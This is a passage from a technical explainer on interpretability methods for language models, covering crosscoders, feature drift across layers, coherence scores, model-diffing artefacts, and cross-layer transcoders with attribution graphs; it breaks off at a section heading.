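These results do not necessarily contradict the 2024 experiment. Demou and colleagues say they used the same settings for both methods. If each per-layer autoencoder also had 16,384 latents with 64 active per token, the eight autoencoders together would have eight times as many latents as the crosscoder, with 512 active per token. The comparison would then resemble the equal-compute comparison in the 18-layer experiment, where separate autoencoders also did better.

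Differences in training could also matter. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* trained a crosscoder on two models, but mentions that crosscoders for several layers were quite sensitive to the initial length of the decoder columns. In *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) also found that a better starting point notably improved their results.

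Soligo and colleagues trained crosscoders with 3,072 latents on five points in the residual stream of a four-layer model that writes children's stories. On average, 14 to 17 latents were active per token, and 13–21% of the variance remained unexplained. The unexplained share was 3.5 to 4.5 times higher at the last layer than at the first, so an average over layers can hide poor reconstruction late in the model. Halving the number of latents gave very similar results, which suggests that dictionary size was not the main limitation.

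*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) found a similar decline with depth. Its crosscoder had 1,536 latents for 17 points in the same kind of model, before and after the attention modules and MLPs. The share of the model's loss that the reconstructions recovered fell from over 90% at the first layer to 13% at the last. Soligo and colleagues report more than 80% at every layer, but their baseline replaces the whole residual stream with zeros. The later paper's baseline removes only the MLP at that layer, which should harm the model less. The reconstruction that scored 98% in the earlier example, with a baseline loss of 12, would score 60% with a baseline loss of 2.5.

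The same paper shows that a list of active latents does not fully explain the computation. At a typical MLP neuron, the latent with the largest effect accounted for only about 30% of the latents' total effect. Keeping only that latent at each neuron retained 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Adding a penalty on interactions between latents raised this to about 60%. A persistent latent may therefore affect a neuron differently depending on which other latents are active.

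Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger release. It includes weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each crosscoder covers four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, and has between 64,000 and a million latents.

To save compute, McDougall and colleagues started each crosscoder from autoencoders already trained on single layers. They first combined latents from the different layers, but many of these represented nearly the same concept. They then went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar latent in each later autoencoder. They measured similarity by the inner product of the earlier latent's decoder column with the later latent's encoder row. During training, the decoder columns stayed fairly close to their starting values.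 The researchers take this to mean that single-layer latents are good approximations to what a crosscoder needs, although training might not move the columns far even if they were poor approximations.

These crosscoders let other researchers look for features that persist across distant layers, but they are less suited to measuring gradual changes in a feature's direction. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the crosscoder covers layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, so a feature could change direction many times between two of them. McDougall and colleagues list the matching of persistent features between adjacent layers as an open problem.

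### How features spread and drift

In the 18-layer experiment, Lindsey and colleagues used the length of a latent's column at each layer to measure how strongly it was present there. Most of the 50 randomly chosen latents they plotted peaked at one layer and weakened in the layers before and after it. The decline was sometimes sudden but more often gradual, and many latents had substantial columns at most or all layers.

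Some of the decline at later layers may come from rescaling, which makes an unchanged component look weaker as activation vectors grow. Dividing each column by the scaling factor for its layer would show whether the feature itself had weakened.

The researchers also compared models of different sizes by training one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models. They then grouped the 30 layers by which latents had long columns in each layer. With four groups, one contained the early layers of all three models and another contained the later layers. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a third group, and those of the two larger models formed a fourth. Layers at similar depths in different models can therefore share more latents than distant layers of the same model do.

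To measure feature drift, Lindsey and colleagues compared the directions of each latent's columns at different layers. Some latents kept nearly the same direction wherever they were strong. Others changed direction at about the same rate as they weakened, and some remained strong throughout the model while their direction changed rapidly. In a random sample of 36 latents, directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but most latents drifted substantially even where they stayed strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream does not carry these features forward unchanged.

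However, a column can change direction between layers even if no feature does. Suppose legal text lies along u at both layer 6 and layer 12, and the model adds formal tone along a perpendicular direction v at layer 12 whenever the text is legal. If formal tone never occurs without legal text, one latent can represent both, with the column u at layer 6 and u + v at layer 12. The cosine between these columns is 0.71, so they differ by 45 degrees, but only because the second column also includes formal tone. The sparsity penalty favours this merged latent for the same reason that it encourages absorption. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from related features that appear at later layers.

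### Before and after an MLP

Lindsey and colleagues looked for a source of drift by training a crosscoder around a single MLP. The encoder reads the residual stream just before the MLP. The decoder reconstructs both that vector and the output the MLP adds to the stream, whereas a transcoder would predict only the output.

For each latent, they calculated the length of the output column as a share of the two columns' total length. The shares formed three clear groups:

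- Latents with a column only in the stream before the MLP represent features that the MLP does not write.
- Latents with a column only in the output represent features that the MLP seems to compute.
- Shared latents have columns in both places.

Penalizing the sum of lengths can remove short columns, so some latents in the first two groups may belong in the third. Repeating the experiment with the alternative penalty would help check this.

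For latents that appear only in the output, the researchers could also estimate which earlier features they came from. If the encoder row for a new latent i is w_i, and latent j has strength z_j and column d_j before the MLP, then j contributes

z_j (w_i·d_j)

to the reading of latent i. They often found that the new latent represented a more abstract concept and that its strongest inputs were specific examples of it. One new latent was active on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each of its inputs was active on one of these words in particular contexts. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the idea that MLPs combine specific features into general ones.

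Lindsey and colleagues took shared latents whose output column made up between 30% and 70% of the total length, and compared each latent's column before the MLP with its column in the MLP's output. The two directions were positively but fairly weakly related on average, and this varied a lot from latent to latent. They suggest that MLPs pass many features on without changing their meaning but write them along a different direction.

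This could produce gradual drift. Suppose a feature lies along u with strength 1 before the MLP, and the MLP adds 0.75v, with v perpendicular to u. The output column then makes up 43% of the total length. The stream after the MLP contains u + 0.75v, which has a cosine of 0.8 with u. If the next two MLPs each add 0.75 along a new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the cosine with u falls to 0.61. The original component along u remains, but it is a smaller part of the direction the crosscoder learns for the feature.

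### Could drift explain why latents switch off?

Crosscoder latents often span many layers, but Lawson and colleagues found that when one dictionary is shared across all layers, most latents are active at only one layer on a single prompt. Feature drift might explain both results, but the two groups studied different models, and neither tested this explanation by training both kinds of autoencoder on the same model.

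Suppose a feature has strength 4 and its direction turns by 25 degrees at each layer. A latent whose fixed direction matches the feature at layer 8 would read 4 there, 3.6 at layer 9, 2.6 at layer 10 and 1.0 at layer 11. If a latent needs a reading of 3 to be among the 32 most active, this one switches off at layer 10, and a latent with a better-matching direction may replace it. A crosscoder could represent the feature with one latent at all four layers, because that latent has a different column at each layer.

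A crosscoder latent has only one strength per token, so it cannot switch off at different layers on different tokens. If a feature disappears after layer 9 on some tokens and lasts to layer 18 on others, a single latent for that feature would still contribute to layers 10 to 18 on all of them. The lengths of its decoder columns would reflect an average over tokens. A crosscoder with enough latents could reduce the reconstruction error by using one latent for the short version and another for the long version. With too few latents, it might use one for both, which would make the feature seem more persistent than it is on many tokens.

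To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train both kinds of autoencoder on the same model and find tokens where a fixed-direction latent is active at layer 8 but not at layer 10. They could then measure how much of the layer 10 activation vector lies along the matching crosscoder latent's column for that layer. If this component is still strong on those tokens, after accounting for interference from other active latents, the feature has probably changed direction. If it is weak on those tokens but strong on others, the feature has ended, and the crosscoder's single strength does not show this.

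## Whether crosscoder latents draw on more than one layer

A crosscoder latent can help to reconstruct every layer while its activation depends on only one, as in the quotation example. It has a decoder column at every layer, which is why Barez and colleagues describe it as able to capture patterns that persist through layers, but its encoder rows are separate weights and can be close to zero at all layers but one. Using more layers to compute the activation lowers the training loss only if they add information, for instance because different features interfere at each layer.

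### Two coherence scores

Demou and colleagues score writing and reading separately. Both scores divide a sum over layers by its largest term:

norm coherence = (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_L) / (largest n_l)

functional coherence = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_L) / (largest s_l).

Here n_l is the length of the latent's column at layer l, and s_l is the average relative change in the latent's strength, over many tokens, when layer l's activation vector is replaced with zeros at the crosscoder's input and the other layers are left unchanged. Each score is 1 if a single layer accounts for everything and L if all layers count equally.

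The average makes sense only over tokens on which the latent is active before any layer is zeroed. The formula divides by the latent's original strength plus 10^−8, so if zeroing a layer activated the latent on even one token where it had been inactive, that token would dominate the average.

Take an invented latent over four layers, with a strength of 2 and no bias:

| Layer | Column length | Contribution to strength | Strength without this layer | Relative change |
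|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

If the proportions are the same on every token, norm coherence is 3.5/1.0 = 3.5 and functional coherence is 1.0/0.9 = 1.1. The latent writes to all four layers almost equally but depends almost entirely on layer 2. If each layer contributed 0.5 instead, the strength would still be 2 and norm coherence 3.5, but functional coherence would be 4.

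### High norm coherence, low functional coherence

Demou and colleagues applied both scores to the eight-layer BatchTopK crosscoders that they had compared with per-layer autoencoders. On Pythia-410M, where the crosscoders covered layers 8 to 15 of 24, the standard version's latents had an average norm coherence above 7, out of a maximum of 8, but an average functional coherence of about 2.

The first number is less impressive than it looks, because neighbouring middle layers have similar activation vectors and these crosscoders had no penalty on column length. A column would therefore shrink to zero only if the latent's strength did not help reconstruct that layer.

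Demou and colleagues regard the second number as a structural failure to learn features that span layers, but a latent that reads one layer can still represent a feature that persists through eight layers. Every latent in the weakly causal crosscoders of Lindsey and colleagues reads a single layer by design, so its functional coherence is exactly 1.

### Sharing weights and masking layers

Demou and colleagues attribute low functional coherence to two causes. First, a standard crosscoder learns separate encoder and decoder matrices for each layer, and nothing connects a latent's weights at layer 8 to its weights at layer 9. (The shared strength does connect the decoder columns to some extent, since it multiplies all of them.) Second, the loss doesn't penalize a latent for depending on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, has a remedy for each.

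The first remedy is factorisation. Stacking the encoder matrices of all L layers gives a block of d × m × L weights. Instead of learning each weight separately, the fmxcoder computes it from three small matrices:

weight(j, i, l) = trace(A_j B_i C_l).

Each coordinate j of the activation vector has a matrix A_j, each latent i has a matrix B_i, and each layer l has a matrix C_l. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. If all three were single numbers, every latent would have the same profile across layers, scaled up or down. Larger matrices let latents have different profiles, but a change to B_i still affects latent i at every layer. The decoder has the same structure with its own matrices.

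The paper calls this factorisation low-rank, although in the main experiments it barely reduces the number of encoder weights specific to each latent. The matrix sizes were chosen to match the standard crosscoder's total number of parameters. For Pythia-410M, B_i is 302 by 27, so each latent has 8,154 encoder weights of its own, compared with 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 in the standard version.

The second remedy is random layer masking. During training, each layer's vector has a probability p, usually 0.05, of being replaced with zeros before it reaches the encoder. The crosscoder must still reconstruct the original vectors at all eight layers.

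Masking favours latents that read from several layers. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to each of eight layers. A latent that reads only one layer switches off on the 5% of tokens where that layer is masked, and the squared error summed over the eight layers is then 8. Masking therefore adds 0.4 to its average error over all tokens. A latent that takes an eighth of its strength from each layer loses only an eighth for each masked layer, so masking adds about 0.07 to its average error.

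### Reconstruction and probing

Factorisation removed most of the standard crosscoder's disadvantage in reconstruction. Without masking, factorised crosscoders left 6.4% of the variance unexplained on GPT-2 small, 0.8% on Pythia-410M, 2.2% on Pythia-1.4B and 13.7% on Gemma 2 2B, close to the autoencoders' figures. Masking raised these values only slightly. The mean squared error was 25–50% lower than the standard crosscoder's.

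Extra capacity cannot explain this improvement. Any factorised crosscoder is also a standard crosscoder with particular weights, so the standard version could in principle reconstruct just as well. Its higher error probably means training did not find good weights. Demou and colleagues used the same optimiser settings for both versions, and other researchers have found that crosscoders for several layers are sensitive to their starting values. Better tuning might therefore close part of the gap without factorisation.

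For sparse probing, Demou and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated the classes in each of six tasks, which included news topics, programming languages and the sentiment of reviews. The average F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Per-layer autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
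| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorisation alone did best on every model. The scores are harder to judge in absolute terms. If the classes were balanced, a classifier that always predicted the positive class would have an F1 score of 67%, slightly higher than the per-layer autoencoders' scores.

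The paper also uses Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart a latent's strengths are on positive and negative examples. On Gemma 2 2B, this distance rose from 0.0002 to 0.2 with factorisation. But the distance grows with the scale of the strengths, and nothing fixed that scale, since larger strengths with shorter columns give the same reconstruction. The F1 scores do not depend on that scale.

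### What the judge counted

A language model, GPT-4o mini, also judged whether each latent's strongest tokens shared a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as punctuation. With both remedies, the number of semantic latents rose on every model:

| Model | Semantic, standard | Semantic, both remedies | Surface, standard | Surface, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 | 2,045 | 2,948 | 5,934 |
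| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 | 3,184 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 8,693 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 3,319 | 6,624 | 4,153 |

On Pythia-410M, the judge put 20% of the standard crosscoder's latents in either category, compared with 63% for the fmxcoder. Some of the increase may come from latents that were dead or had no clear pattern in the standard version. The comparison also leaves out factorisation without masking, so it cannot show which remedy helped. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that an inexpensive judge does not always reliably separate shared meaning from shared grammar.

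### What raised functional coherence

On Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed near 2 with either factorisation or masking alone, and roughly doubled when the crosscoder had both. Demou and colleagues suggest that in a standard crosscoder, masking adjusts the weights only at layers a latent already reads. This is plausible because when masking removes the one layer a latent reads, the latent is usually inactive, so training does not change its weights on that token. In a factorised crosscoder, updates on other tokens change a latent's weights at every layer together.

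As p rose from 0 to 0.1 in the factorised version, average functional coherence rose from about 2 to about 4, while probing scores fell by up to 14 points. Using an eighth of the parameters worsened reconstruction and probing, but functional coherence without masking stayed between 1.5 and 2.1.

The paper's examples suggest that latents with high functional coherence represent concepts. In the fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, latents for verbs of advocacy and for US states and cities scored 7.1 and 6.9, while latents for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0. But the version without masking, whose latents on Pythia-410M depended on about two layers, scored best at probing for news topics and sentiment. If drawing on more layers made a latent represent a concept, masking should have improved those scores.

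All the main results come from one training run per model and version. The advantages of factorisation are large and appear on all four models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences could be noise. The study also covers only eight middle layers, one dictionary size and one sparsity rule.

### Does functional coherence measure persistence?

When several layers contain the same information, a latent's functional coherence depends on which of those layers the encoder uses, which is arbitrary. The latent in the quotation example would have a functional coherence of 4 if the encoder averaged the readings from all four layers and 1 if it used only layer 8, even though the feature spans the same number of layers in both cases.

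As a control to show how much this matters, researchers could train a crosscoder on eight identical copies of one layer's activation vector, so that every feature is present in all eight. If functional coherence were still about 2, the same score on real layers would not be evidence that features are confined to a few layers.

Masking also makes functional coherence a less independent test, because the score measures the effect of zeroing one layer, and training with masked layers reduces the damage this causes. The higher scores confirm that training changed the encoder as intended, but they do not show that the crosscoder found features that last longer. A more independent test would use regression to predict each latent's strength from one layer at a time. This would show which layers contain the information, whether or not the encoder uses them.

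A latent can also depend on two layers and still have low functional coherence. Suppose its strength is the reading at layer 9 minus the reading at layer 8, so that it detects what layer 9 added. If the readings are 3 at layer 9 and 2 at layer 8, its strength is 1. Removing layer 8 would raise the strength to 3, and removing layer 9 would make the ReLU set it to 0. The relative changes are 2 and 1, so functional coherence is only 1.5.

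Zeroing a layer's activations also removes their average. If that average adds 1 to a latent's pre-activation on every token and the bias subtracts 1, zeroing the layer changes the latent's strength even if the layer has no information about the feature. Replacing the activations with their average instead of zeros would avoid this.

Neither coherence score tests whether the language model uses the feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares checkpoints from one model's training, comes closer by estimating how setting a latent to zero would change the probability the model assigns to a correct completion relative to a wrong one. For a crosscoder that spans layers, researchers could subtract a latent's contribution at one layer at a time and measure the change in the same relative probability.

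### Artefacts from comparing two models

Columns can also mislead in other ways in crosscoders that compare two models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* identifies two caused by the L1 penalty. The first is complete shrinkage, described in the previous section, in which the penalty shrinks a weak column to zero even though the feature is still present.

The second, latent decoupling, replaces one shared latent with several separate ones. This could also happen between layers, because one quotation latent with columns at four layers gives the same reconstruction and L1 penalty as four latents with one column each. Only a shortage of latents favours the single latent. An L1 crosscoder could therefore make one persistent feature look like several single-layer features.

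To detect both problems, the paper introduces latent scaling. For a latent that seems to exist only in the chat model, it finds the number β that minimises

Σ_t ‖β z_i(t) d_i − y(t)‖²,

where t runs over tokens, d_i is the latent's column for the chat model, and y is first the base model's reconstruction error and then its reconstruction. Each β is divided by the corresponding value for the chat model. A high ratio for the error indicates shrinkage, because the crosscoder left the feature out. A high ratio for the reconstruction indicates decoupling, because other latents already represent it.

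On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that an L1 crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed this test. With BatchTopK, both problems almost disappeared. BatchTopK does not penalize column length, and it counts two active latents as two even when their combined length equals that of a single latent.

A causal test gave a similar result. The researchers added latents to the base model's activation vectors, ran the results through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's. For BatchTopK, the half of the latents that ranked as most specific to the chat model by column length closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. For L1, ranking by column length did not identify the more useful half.

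This matters for the measurements by Lindsey and colleagues, which rely on column lengths from L1 crosscoders. Latent scaling could check their results if it were modified. It assumes that a feature has the same direction in both sets of activations, which is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for distant layers. Fitting a new direction at each layer, instead of only a number β, would allow for feature drift.

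BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents. In the paper's example, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models, for a total of 1.2, is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. With eight layers, a latent that reduces the error by only 0.15 at each would also be chosen, because its total is the same. A crosscoder may therefore miss features present at only one layer, which would make the network's features look more persistent than they are. When the researchers selected latents separately for each model, they got more model-specific latents, but decoupling affected these more.

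A shortage of latents may also distort the layer-specific ones that remain. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one of two models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many were polysemantic. They reproduced the difference in frequency on artificial data when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features. A shared latent has twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large, and an exclusive latent has to be useful on more tokens to compete. The imbalance could be greater in a crosscoder for 18 layers, where a latent for a feature of one layer competes with latents that reduce the error at all 18.

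The remedy forces about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to be shared and reduces the penalty on them by 80–90%. These shared latents absorb much of what the models have in common, and the exclusive latents become less frequent and easier to interpret.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that neither this remedy nor BatchTopK is enough when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour, because small, rare differences barely affect the reconstruction error. They add a loss on the difference between the two models' activation vectors and allow only non-shared latents to explain it. In tests on ten fine-tuned models, they found latents that could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. Between adjacent layers, the difference x_9 − x_8 is what layer 9's attention module and MLP added, so the same loss would separate features that a layer writes from those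 it passes on.

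## Cross-layer transcoders

Autoencoders and crosscoders describe what activation vectors contain, but they don't directly show how a network computes one feature from another. The nonlinear step inside each MLP makes it hard to work out how much a latent at layer 8 contributes to a latent at layer 9. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a sparse code, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this method to trace features through the MLPs of language models.

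### Predicting what the MLPs add

Write r_l for the residual stream just before the MLP of layer l and, as before, p_l for what that MLP adds. A per-layer transcoder computes

z_l = JumpReLU(W_l r_l)

p̂_l = D_l z_l.

In a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, each latent also has columns for the MLPs of all later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, keep the same encoder but predict the MLP's output as

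p̂_l = D_(1→l) z_1 + D_(2→l) z_2 + … + D_(l→l) z_l,

where D_(j→l) holds the columns that link the latents of layer j to the MLP output of layer l. They train all the layers together to minimise

Σ_l ‖p_l − p̂_l‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖D_i‖ z_i).

Here c is a constant and ‖D_i‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of latent i's columns end to end. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1, so a latent's penalty stays near λ once the latent is strongly active.

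| Model | Layers each latent reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | one | that layer's MLP output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | one | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |
| Acausal crosscoder | all | the residual stream at every layer |

Like a CLT, a weakly causal crosscoder reads one layer per latent, but it reconstructs the residual stream rather than MLP outputs. If the MLP of layer 4 writes a feature that stays unchanged until layer 18, a crosscoder latent needs a column at every layer from 4 to 18, while a CLT latent needs only the column for layer 4 because no later MLP adds to it. A CLT latent with many columns therefore represents something that later MLPs keep writing.

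Activation vectors grow with depth, so an unchanged component becomes relatively weaker, and a model may have to amplify a feature repeatedly to keep it readable. Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in an 18-layer research model. Some of their CLT latents contributed mainly to one layer or a few, others to every layer through the last, and most were in between.

### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on the 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% with 88 active latents per token, and the largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7% with 235 active latents per token.

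The replacement model is the language model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's prediction, while attention works as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a GPT-2 small CLT with about 590,000 latents, of which 79 were active per token.

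Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. The CLT learns from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer receives vectors that earlier errors have changed. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image model, where replacing only late MLPs barely affected performance but replacing all of them for every part of the image reduced it.

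### From latents to a graph

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model. They add the CLT's error, p_l − p̂_l, back in as a fixed vector at every layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the layer normalisation divisors. Every activation on that prompt then equals the original model's. This match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the latents are right.

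The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' thresholds. Before its threshold, each latent's reading is a plain sum of contributions from the input tokens, earlier latents and error vectors. The attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. Leaving out attention and normalisation, the arrow from latent s, which reads layer j, to latent t, which reads a later layer l, has the weight

z_s w_t·(d_(s→j) + d_(s→j+1) + … + d_(s→l−1)),

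where w_t is the encoder row of latent t and the d's are columns of latent s. Suppose s reads layer 2, has strength 3, and has the columns (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) for layers 2, 3 and 4. If t reads layer 4 with the row (0.8, 0.6), the contribution is 3 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 3.6. The column for layer 4 doesn't count, because t reads the stream before that layer's MLP adds its output. Attention can also carry a contribution to another token, and with the patterns fixed, this step is linear too.

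Error vectors have arrows going out but none coming in, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In a request for malware disguised by scrambling words, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from. Full graphs are also too large to read, so researchers remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

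Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They grouped related latents by hand. In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to activate latents that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

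To test this, the researchers suppressed one group of latents at a time in the original model by setting their strengths to a negative multiple of the original values. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas and "say Austin" latents but barely affected the "say a capital" latents, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing the "capital" latents left the Texas latents largely unchanged. When the "say a capital" latents were suppressed, the model no longer named a capital.

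They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is better evidence than the suppressions, because suppressing many latents could change an answer by disrupting the model. Disruption alone would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state.

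An August 2025 report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, describes a similar graph for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. That graph also has a path through Texas and a shortcut that skips it.

These are selected successes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interventions can also have only roughly the expected effect. On the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final digit 6, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the latents for the final digit 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

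### How well interventions match the graph

A CLT latent contributes to several MLP outputs, so changing it is more complicated than changing a latent at one layer. Adding the change at each layer in turn could count some of it twice, because the MLP of layer 3, for example, may already respond to the change at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for those layers in advance, and hold them fixed while the model runs.

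This makes some confirmations trivial. The researchers impose the latent's direct effects on other latents within the chosen range, so those effects have to match the graph. Indirect effects and effects beyond the range can differ from it. For this reason, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues regard changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence.

For each of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues set each latent in the graph to zero and measured how much later latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. The researchers held MLP outputs fixed from the latent's own layer to two layers later, which probably produced some of this agreement.

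They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, more in the size of the effects than in their direction. Larger dictionaries did worse, especially at matching the size of the effects. The graphs are therefore least reliable for effects across many layers, which are the ones that matter for long-lasting features.

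Many experiments also needed unusually large changes to the latents. Setting them to zero often didn't change the answer, so the researchers had to use negative strengths. They think their interventions only partly capture the real mechanisms.

### Comparison with per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model. Both had 10 million latents in total. The table gives results for two of their example prompts:

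| Prompt | Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy about capital cities | average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via" | replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via" | completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Path length is the number of arrows from an input token to the output, averaged with more weight on influential paths. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens through latents rather than from errors. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's input comes from something other than an error. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders was the largest improvement they found across their test prompts.

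However, a CLT for L layers has about L/2 times as many decoder weights as per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters, CLTs generally did better, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. In the image model, the two kinds of transcoder behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLPs.

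There may be no way to get the benefit of cross-layer transcoders with much less compute. A skip transcoder adds a linear map from the MLP's input directly to the predicted output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that skip transcoders balanced interpretable latents against damage to the model's predictions better than sparse autoencoders did. But on GPT-2, skip connections lowered the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders without improving their replacement scores.

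### When the graph is too short

A CLT's shorter paths are easier to follow, but the network may take more steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the CLT reduced to latents at layer 1. This loses little if each layer only amplifies the previous one. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the CLT graph omits this interaction. If the model does work this way, the CLT has found a different mechanism that gives the same result.

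*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a network whose mechanism is known. The researchers set its weights by hand to compute "exactly one of a and b is true, and exactly one of c and d is true", with 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons,

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second layer has one neuron, which adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The answer thus depends on intermediate results from the first layer.

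When trained on all 16 inputs, a CLT and per-layer transcoders both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoders learned the second step, but the CLT never activated a latent in the second layer. Instead, four latents in its first layer each detected one of the four inputs with a true answer and directly supplied the outputs of both layers, so the CLT's graph would show only one of the network's two steps.

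On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the network activates two neurons in the first layer and one in the second. A CLT latent with the encoder row (1, −1, 1, −1) has a pre-activation of 4 on this input and at most 2 on any other. With a threshold of 3, the latent is active only on this input, so one active latent can replace three active neurons.

The penalty does little to discourage such shortcuts. As in crosscoders, it uses the joined length of a latent's columns, so extra columns add little to it, and the tanh shrinks the increase further. With c = 1, a strength of 3 and columns of length 1, a second column raises the penalty only from 0.995λ to 0.9996λ, whereas a separate latent at the later layer would add another 0.995λ.

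The researchers propose adding up the lengths of the columns instead, as the 2024 crosscoders did. But as long as the sum stays inside the tanh, a strongly active latent still has a penalty of at most λ. This may be why a commenter who tried the sum on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers. Letting each latent write only to the next five layers or so would rule out the longest shortcuts, but not short ones.

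Another commenter suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs between −1 and 1. On (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8), for example, the network outputs 0.2. The shortcut latent has a value of 3.2, and it outputs 0.8 if its column is scaled to give the right answer on the original input. Such tests can expose a wrong mechanism, but passing them doesn't prove that a mechanism is right because, as one of the researchers replied, two different ways of multiplying numbers can agree on every input.

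### Do shortcuts occur in language models?

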